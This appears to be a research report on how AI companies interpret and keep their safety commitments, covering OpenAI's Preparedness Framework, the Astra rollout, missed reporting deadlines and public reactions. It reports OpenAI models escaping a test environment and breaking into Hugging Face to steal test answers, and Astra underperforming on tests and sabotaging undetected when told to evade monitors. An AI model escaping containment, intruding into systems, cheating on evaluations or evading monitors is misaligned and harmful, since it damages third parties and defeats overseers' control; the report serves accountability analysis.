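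The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later listed the case under the heading "Evading the rules". That classification does not settle whether OpenAI also broke California's law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

The 2025 revision probably made this reinterpretation easier. It left long-range autonomy as only a research category, so OpenAI could go without a settled way to measure it. Ten months later, the company made a required safeguard depend on long-range autonomy. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this or cited the earlier change to justify it, but an amendment can affect later compliance by removing a measurement that another rule turns out to depend on.

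### The Hugging Face break-in

Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, the company announced in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a more capable system that OpenAI had not released. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

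Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several AI safety specialists thought the break-in met the Critical threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, believed a plain reading of the threshold covered the break-in but conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough for the first test.

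OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. On 7 August it said that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not name the unreleased system.

Johnston also brought up the February dispute. OpenAI had said that the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and its models had now reportedly operated on their own for days, so he asked where the safeguards were. At least one outsider was therefore judging OpenAI's conduct in July by its reinterpretation in February. But Johnston was already a critic, so his remark is weak evidence of whether people with no settled view had changed their expectations.

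There is not enough evidence to blame the break-in on the February reading. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered every test in which a model could use tools. After retesting, it also believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The models escaped during a test, and it is unclear whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", so even a strict reading in February might have left such tests unmonitored.

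### Astra, from the first warning to release

OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when it tested a new model called Astra. The company said Astra had played no part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
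| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before its first announcement, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company moved Astra work into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

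The two-week pause is harder to interpret. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks, only for the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August OpenAI presented the pause as a response to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later it wrote that the pause had come "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and had given it time to secure its training systems.

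OpenAI gave no start or end date for the pause in either post. The break-in was public by late July, so much of the pause may have taken place before anyone concluded that Astra could be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, and mentioned it alongside the framework's commitment to pause. The measures of 7 August are better evidence than the pause that the rule had an effect, because OpenAI tied them directly to the Critical threshold.

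After the two weeks, OpenAI continued with smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. On 18 August, many other Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority.

OpenAI now required automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

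By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. The model scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and the model found two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

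### Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule

For cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. There is a good case that this rule worked. OpenAI looked for the dangerous ability, announced the result within a day, stopped work that it considered insecure and delayed a valuable product. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

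Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also saw the pause as a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In her view, the point is for companies to take as long as they need to reach a reasonable safety standard. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic, which had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in its announcements about Astra.

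The opposing reading is that OpenAI only partly halted work while it prepared to change the rule. Some Astra training and testing continued throughout August. OpenAI announced the framework's revision eleven days after the first warning and restarted a large run four days before it confirmed the Critical rating.

The correct reading depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, there was little left to halt, because the company announced that day that the safeguards were ready. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI described taking the same approach to thresholds in general in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties. By that standard, the halt should have begun on 7 August.

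It also depends on what OpenAI had "specified" by then. The rule does not require OpenAI to publish anything, so a private standard could have been enough to lift the halt. OpenAI could argue that its new security controls were that standard and that any Astra work that met them could continue. On 18 August, however, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests it was still working out at least some of them while development went on.

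The rule clearly influenced OpenAI, but the company seems to have applied it more narrowly than its wording suggests. "Halt further development" implies that development of the model should stop, but OpenAI acted as if work could continue only with the new controls. This may well be a better rule, since a complete halt would also have stopped the training that made Astra safer. However, OpenAI did not explain in its August announcements how a partial pause satisfied the text, or say that it was making an exception. It therefore probably reinterpreted the rule, though less explicitly than in February.

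In August, OpenAI cited an earlier decision as a reason for caution. It recalled strengthening safeguards and expanding testing in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and wrote that it was "applying the same principle here". A company can therefore use its past compliance as a precedent, just as it might use a past exception.

### No published standard for Critical safeguards

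OpenAI did not publish a general standard for Critical safeguards in any of its three announcements before the release. On 1 September it said its safeguards had to stop malicious users from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It then described what it had done for Astra and reported some results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

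These results are encouraging, but they describe one model. The framework has an appendix for High models that lists required security practices and gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them. OpenAI has not added an equivalent for Critical models. It had expected to update the framework before Astra reached that level, but did not. Outsiders can read that OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, but they have no published Critical standard to compare them with.

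A standard would have been particularly useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI said that it relies primarily on alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the overview did not specify how much loss of monitorability would be too much for a Critical model.

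### The unfinished rewrite

In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* used the stronger word "rewrite" and noted that most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A binding rule of that kind could be stricter than the existing one because it would apply whether or not a model had reached Critical.

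OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November. The latest items on its *Safety* news page at that time covered a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains the company's safeguards from training to deployment, but did not present it as a new version of the framework. The halt rule therefore seems to have remained in the official text for at least three months after OpenAI announced the revision, still without a published standard for meeting it.

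If the new version of the Preparedness Framework drops the requirement to halt development, OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, will not require a halt either. Its top cybersecurity tier has the same definition as Critical, but OpenAI may continue to develop a model in that tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

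### The dispute over the preparedness team

Just before the Astra finding, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and includes the company's denial. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

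In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ only on whether these people still form a team. Constantin worried that no single group now had an overview, though Jain's position may provide one. Axios also listed several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Changes like these could make it harder for a company to remember why it adopted a rule and how it had applied it before. But OpenAI still recognised the danger, issuing its Critical warning about a week after the reported reorganisation.

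### Limits that stayed in place after the rating

OpenAI kept some restrictions after judging Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs, although it had restarted the large one. It planned at first to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It also expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

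A company that had come to treat its safety rules as a formality would have had less reason to accept these limits. But OpenAI chose them itself and described some as temporary, so they don't show how it would apply the halt rule to a second Critical model.

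## Compliance records: promises with dates attached

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt work on Astra depends on what "halt" means. A promise to produce a document by a set date leaves less to argue about, because the only question is whether the document exists by then. Dates also let outsiders track a company across deadlines and see whether one missed deadline makes another more likely.

The table below lists the main cases. It treats launch day as the due date for system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. This date is a convention, since OpenAI and Google promised in 2023 to report on significant new models but didn't say how soon.

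| Promise | Due | Delivered | Company's explanation | Next similar promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its July 2023 computing power for controlling superintelligent AI | July 2027 | Reportedly far short when the team closed in May 2024 | The pledge covered safety work across the company | No comparable pledge |
| Sixteen companies: a safety framework, promised in Seoul | 10 February 2025 | Ten on time, six still missing in December 2025 | No joint explanation | No later deadline shared by all sixteen |
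| OpenAI: system card for Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | None at launch; the card came with wider access | Kept: GPT-4.5, two days after the late card |
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | The release was "experimental" | Mixed |
| OpenAI: system card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Never | Not a frontier model | Kept: o3 and o4-mini, two days after the launch |
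| xAI: final safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None in public | Missed: Grok 4 |
| xAI: model card for Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None at launch | Kept: framework required by California |
| xAI: framework required by California | 1 January 2026 | 30 December 2025 | Not needed | Updated in June 2026 |
| Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks | About the end of 2026 | 6 October 2026 | Not needed | Not yet due |

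### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20 percent. Its computing power came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

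It is hard to say that OpenAI broke the promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of it coming in the fourth. On the last reading, a team receiving 1 to 2 percent was on schedule when OpenAI closed it, and the four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

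The pledge also gets easier to meet every year, because OpenAI fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. It has far more now, so that amount is probably a small part of what it uses today.

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company. Most readers had assumed that the computing power would go to the new team, because the original announcement introduced the two as one effort. This reinterpretation makes the promise almost impossible to check from outside, because OpenAI decides which of its work counts as safety.

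Kahn's sources gave two explanations for the refusals inside the company. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings. In neither account did earlier refusals cause later ones, although the refusals can look at first like a series of small exceptions, each making the next easier.

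### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

In the same month, OpenAI and six other companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far all sixteen had followed through by the end of 2024. The commitments had no due dates, so the study measures whether companies could show they had acted, not whether they had acted on time.

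Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For example, they turned the commitment on protecting model weights into three questions, about cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored a point only if it had itself published enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

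The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had only five months to comply. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45. Both groups had at least fifteen months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

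Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company scored more than two points out of three. The five companies that scored any points could have earned at most ten of the 48 available, or 21 percent.

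Companies scored highest, averaging 92 percent, on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace where they came from. Half the companies got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep the details private. Similarly, a point doesn't show that the commitment changed what the company did, and the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although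 the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

The rules also excluded leaks and journalism, so the study could not consider what Kahn's sources had said about the Superalignment team. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research and came first overall. A ranking based on disclosure favors companies that publish a lot. That has some value, but the ranking can't detect a promise that a company quietly fails to keep.

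### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies, a slightly different group, promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, this time with the next summit as the deadline. By the time that summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, ten of the sixteen had published something. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver had done so well before the summit, while Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in February.

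In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four of the other six still had no published framework, according to METR's list of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

Of the four companies that signed up after the summit, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax did not. That left eight of twenty signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The other five are based elsewhere, so the failure to publish is not specific to Chinese companies.

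The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that only six had fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten that had not, although both had published documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six organisations got an F. These grades are one watchdog's opinion, and the promises are loose enough for others to disagree. Stelling and colleagues also found many frameworks too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

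The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that published to do so. Six of the ten took nearly all of the almost nine months they had. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but it is hard to see why so many would have finished in the same few days without a deadline.

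The deadline seems to have stopped mattering to the companies that missed it. A late framework would still have been useful, but none of the six produced one in the following ten months. Perhaps they never intended to, and several may also have decided that their models weren't powerful enough to need one.

### xAI's two late documents

xAI met the Seoul date with a draft of eight pages and promised a revised version within three months. The new deadline, 10 May 2025, was entirely its own choice. It passed without any acknowledgement from the company, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, credited the Midas Project with noticing.

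On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had not published a safety report with it. The final framework and a model card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August, making the framework 102 days late and the card 42 days late.

The Midas Project called xAI's framework six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline because it considered the February draft mostly placeholders. By that count, xAI missed the same commitment twice, first by delivering an unfinished draft and then by overrunning the extension it had given itself.

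xAI did better with its next deadline. California required large developers to publish a safety framework from 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) updated its own on 30 December, stating that it complied with the law. The company and the subject were the same as before, but the state could now impose fines. xAI had also already written most of what it needed, so the threat of fines may not fully explain the improvement.

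### Late and missing system cards

The other misses come from companies that usually publish on time. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card, which describes the tool's safety tests, 23 days later, on 25 February, the same day it opened the tool to cheaper plans.

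Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and described it as its most intelligent model. The company said it would publish a model card once the model was generally available, because this release was only experimental. Within a week, however, Google had offered the experimental version to all Gemini app users, including those who paid nothing. The card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after launch but well before general availability in June.

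GPT-4.1 is a different case because OpenAI never planned to publish a system card for it. When the company released the model to software developers on 14 April, it said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. This had some basis in the 2023 commitments, which covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. In May it published some test results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page of safety scores, without the explanation that a card would include.

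The companies' reasons for these decisions may matter more than the delays. Google chooses which models to call "experimental", and the label could apply to the first weeks of almost any launch. "Not a frontier model" is narrower, because it can hardly describe a company's best model, but it could still cover most of what a large developer releases in a year. If either company treats its explanation as a settled rule, many more models could lack a timely report without anybody deciding to publish less.

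So far there is only slight evidence of this at Google. In early 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, without publishing a new model card. When the Midas Project asked why, Google replied that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days before they could read its safety report. That is shorter than the three-week delay in 2025, and Google did not repeat its argument about experimental releases.

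### Whether one missed date predicts the next

xAI and OpenAI account for four of the misses in the table. After three of them, the company kept its next similar promise. Only xAI's late framework led straight to another miss, with Grok 4. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that one missed date leads to another.

This evidence is very weak, though. OpenAI published the card for o3 and o4-mini two days after it released GPT-4.1 without one. Staff must have written most of the card by then, so the earlier decision had no time to affect it. The promise xAI kept was also required by law. Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 can't settle the question either, since the company changed the testing interval afterwards.

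The cases are also a biased selection. Journalists and watchdogs write about missing reports, but hardly anyone writes about a card published on launch day. Anthropic's early completion of its jailbreak goal attracted far less attention than xAI's missed deadline. A proper test would need a list of every launch by each company, with the date of each report.

Even a complete list might be too short to show a precedent effect. Suppose a company publishes on time for 90 percent of launches that follow a kept promise, but for only 70 percent of those that follow a missed one. That would be a large effect, but a researcher would need about 60 launches of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. No developer has missed anything like 60 deadlines. Pooling companies would give a larger sample, but then a company that is always late for some other reason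 would make it look as though one miss caused the next.

A company's usual behaviour is probably a better guide than its latest miss to whether it will meet its next deadline. Most of the companies that published nothing by the Seoul deadline continued to publish nothing, while OpenAI and Google, which normally issue reports, resumed doing so after their lapses.

### The White House accord of September 2026

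Six companies will soon face the same new set of deadlines. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, with independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

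The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in its place.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Not yet due |
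| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Not yet due |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Not yet due |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check whether it is keeping to the accord | Not yet due |

These promises are more precise than those of 2023, but a company could still meet the date without achieving much. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline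 for external auditor*.

Some of the five are easier for outsiders to check than others. A company has to announce its plan for technical controls, so anyone can see whether it has. Outsiders can also check an auditor if the company names one. Internal standards could exist on 31 January without anyone outside having read them, the same difficulty Wang and colleagues had with the security of model weights.

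Meeting a deadline will also mean more for some companies than for others. When it agreed to hire an auditor, OpenAI had already arranged for four outside organisations to assess its models from within, so it may have little left to do. SpaceX will be more interesting to watch because of xAI's record in 2025.

The accord has an advantage over the earlier cases in that all six companies face the same deadlines. If they also faced the same pressures, differences between them would be easier to attribute to their histories. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have a late or missing document in the first table. But six companies is a small sample. If exactly three are late, there is a one in twenty chance that they will be those three even if past misses make no difference.

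## Reactions and experiments: whether expectations change

Compliance records show what companies did, but an exception can also change what people expect of them. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, many people who follow the company commented on it publicly. Their comments are fairly direct evidence about expectations, but most mix a judgement of the company with a prediction about it. Experiments can separate the two, although their participants judged presidents and game partners rather than AI companies.

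### Disapproval and changed predictions

Five weeks after the change, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the reactions of about twenty people in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort at safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. He did not count these outsiders, and most of the people he quoted were already worried about advanced AI, so their reactions don't represent the views of the public or even the industry.

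Most of them disapproved of the change, but several of these critics were angry at the company for doing exactly what they had expected.

| Person | Reaction | Change in what they expected |
|---|---|---|
| A reader commenting on the post | Felt foolish for having believed the policy | Large loss of trust |
| Rob Bensinger | Suspects people at AI companies of rationalising broken promises | Gradual loss of trust, based on several companies' conduct |
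| Ruben Bloom | Sees a pattern of abandoned assurances | None, having predicted it years earlier |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Calls the policy empty | None, having never believed it |
| I.M.J. McInnis | Glad that Anthropic said it openly | None, having already allowed for it |

The anonymous reader no longer trusted Anthropic's statements. The reader also preferred to assume that the company would give in to threats from the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and to be pleasantly surprised if it didn't. Anthropic did not back down in its dispute with Hegseth's department, and Mowshowitz gave it credit for that. A company can abandon one commitment and hold firm on something else, so lowering expectations on every issue can be a mistake.

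Bloom's complaint comes closest to describing a precedent. In 2022, Anthropic employees reassured Bloom that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later pushed the frontier, and the Responsible Scaling Policy became the new reassurance. After version 3.0 of the policy, Bloom listed the two reassurances together. Mowshowitz acknowledged that Anthropic may never have explicitly made the first promise, but Bloom still counted it against the company.

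Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She had always thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom The Midas Project quotes, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

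Version 3.0 confirmed what all these people already thought. This fits the earlier Bayesian example, in which observers who already had little trust could not lose much more. The amount of criticism is therefore a poor measure of how far expectations moved, because some of the harshest critics had the least reason to revise theirs.

A better way to measure this would be to ask the same people, before and after a revision, how likely the company was to delay a dangerous model. The nearest thing in Mowshowitz's collection is a prediction market. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued that the policy had a substantial chance of forcing the company to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, set up a market on that prediction. The market stood at about zero by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

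Mowshowitz did not give the market price just before the revision, so it is unclear how much version 3.0 moved it. The market's question is also partly about the policy's text. With most of the rule removed, what remained could hardly force a pause, though Anthropic might still choose one. Mowshowitz made his own forecast easier to check by promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself.

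### People who preferred the weaker promise

Some observers thought Anthropic had become more credible by promising less. Mowshowitz believed the company had broken its word, but he thought saying so in advance showed more integrity than changing the policy silently just before a release. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He thought the new commitments still mattered because outsiders could verify more of them.

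Drake Thomas, another employee, considered version 3.0 a substantial improvement but felt something like grief for the original. Thomas admitted that the first version and many employees, including Thomas, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Thomas still expected Anthropic to do what its published policy says, though that prediction is limited because Anthropic can change the policy.

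Habryka objected when Thomas then described Anthropic as "committed" to a new reporting duty. He argued that the company had just explained at length why people shouldn't treat the policy as a set of hard promises, so nobody could accuse it of breaking one. He suggested "intending" instead.

Observers can find a new promise more believable than the old one without expecting it to make AI safer. Suppose they gave Anthropic a 30 percent chance of keeping its old promise to pause, and now give it a 95 percent chance of publishing the new Risk Reports on time. The old promise might still have done more to prevent a catastrophe. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

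Mowshowitz also predicted that the change would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The first large test is some evidence against this prediction. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and did not cite Anthropic's example as a reason to carry on. But OpenAI was recovering from the Hugging Face break-in, and might have slowed down less without it.

### Scorecards before and after

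The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The table below gives overall grades from two editions, one from before version 3.0 and one from after, for the five companies they cover whose frameworks have appeared in earlier comparisons.

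| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework revised between editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D | F | Yes |

The grades do not correspond to the revisions. Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its central commitment, and Meta's grade rose after it loosened its rule against release. OpenAI's grade fell though its framework had not changed.

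This is less surprising than it looks, because only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover topics such as watermarks and user privacy, and the July edition added two, on safety incidents and military use. Even the framework grades measure how well a company identifies and manages risk, not how likely it is to keep its promises.

The reviewers' comments are more useful. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause alone if they approached a danger line, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They advised Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments", so they evidently thought the company had lost some credibility, but they did not estimate how much. Their opinion of the industry was already low before version 3.0. Cumming (2025) announced the institute's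 December edition under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July findings but cautioned about their source. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. They are well informed but not neutral, and the expectations of a panel that trusted the companies more might have had more room to drop.

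On public radio, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) then introduced an interview on the index by saying that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. That description is misleading for the best-known changes, Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's new release rule, which both companies announced. Listeners who knew only the broadcast could reasonably have concluded that both companies hid the changes. A company that revises a commitment openly may therefore lose some of the trust it would have lost by concealing the revision, because few people read the original announcement.

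### Voters and leaders who back down

Political scientists have tested how people react to broken commitments by using scenarios about hypothetical presidents. The theory is that a leader who threatens another country and then backs down will face a penalty at home, called an audience cost. If the penalty is large enough, leaders will avoid empty threats, so other countries can take their threats seriously.

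The penalty is hard to observe in historical cases, because leaders who expect a large one tend not to make threats they may have to abandon. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem with a survey experiment. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the invasion continued, but didn't send them. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. Approval was 16 points lower when the president had backed down. Of the people who disapproved, 72 percent gave the president's inconsistency as the reason.

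Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, repeated the experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online and added two features that make it more relevant to safety commitments. First, in some versions the president promised to stay out of the war and then joined it. Like a company's promise not to release a model, this is a promise to refrain from something. Second, in some versions a president who changed course cited new information about the national interest, with the agreement of military experts.

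| What the president said first | What the president did | New information cited | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

Abandoning a threat without explanation reduced approval by 22 points, which is consistent with Tomz's result given the margin of error. Breaking a promise to stay out reduced it by 12 points. Neither penalty appeared when the president changed course because of new information. A president who backed down for that reason was more popular than one who had never made a threat, perhaps because respondents approved of a leader avoiding an unwise war.

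Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the same excuse, new information, in 2012. They found that 39 percent approved of a president who backed down after citing it, compared with 33 percent for one who had stayed out from the start. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so it is safer to conclude that a good reason can remove the penalty for backing down than that it raises approval.

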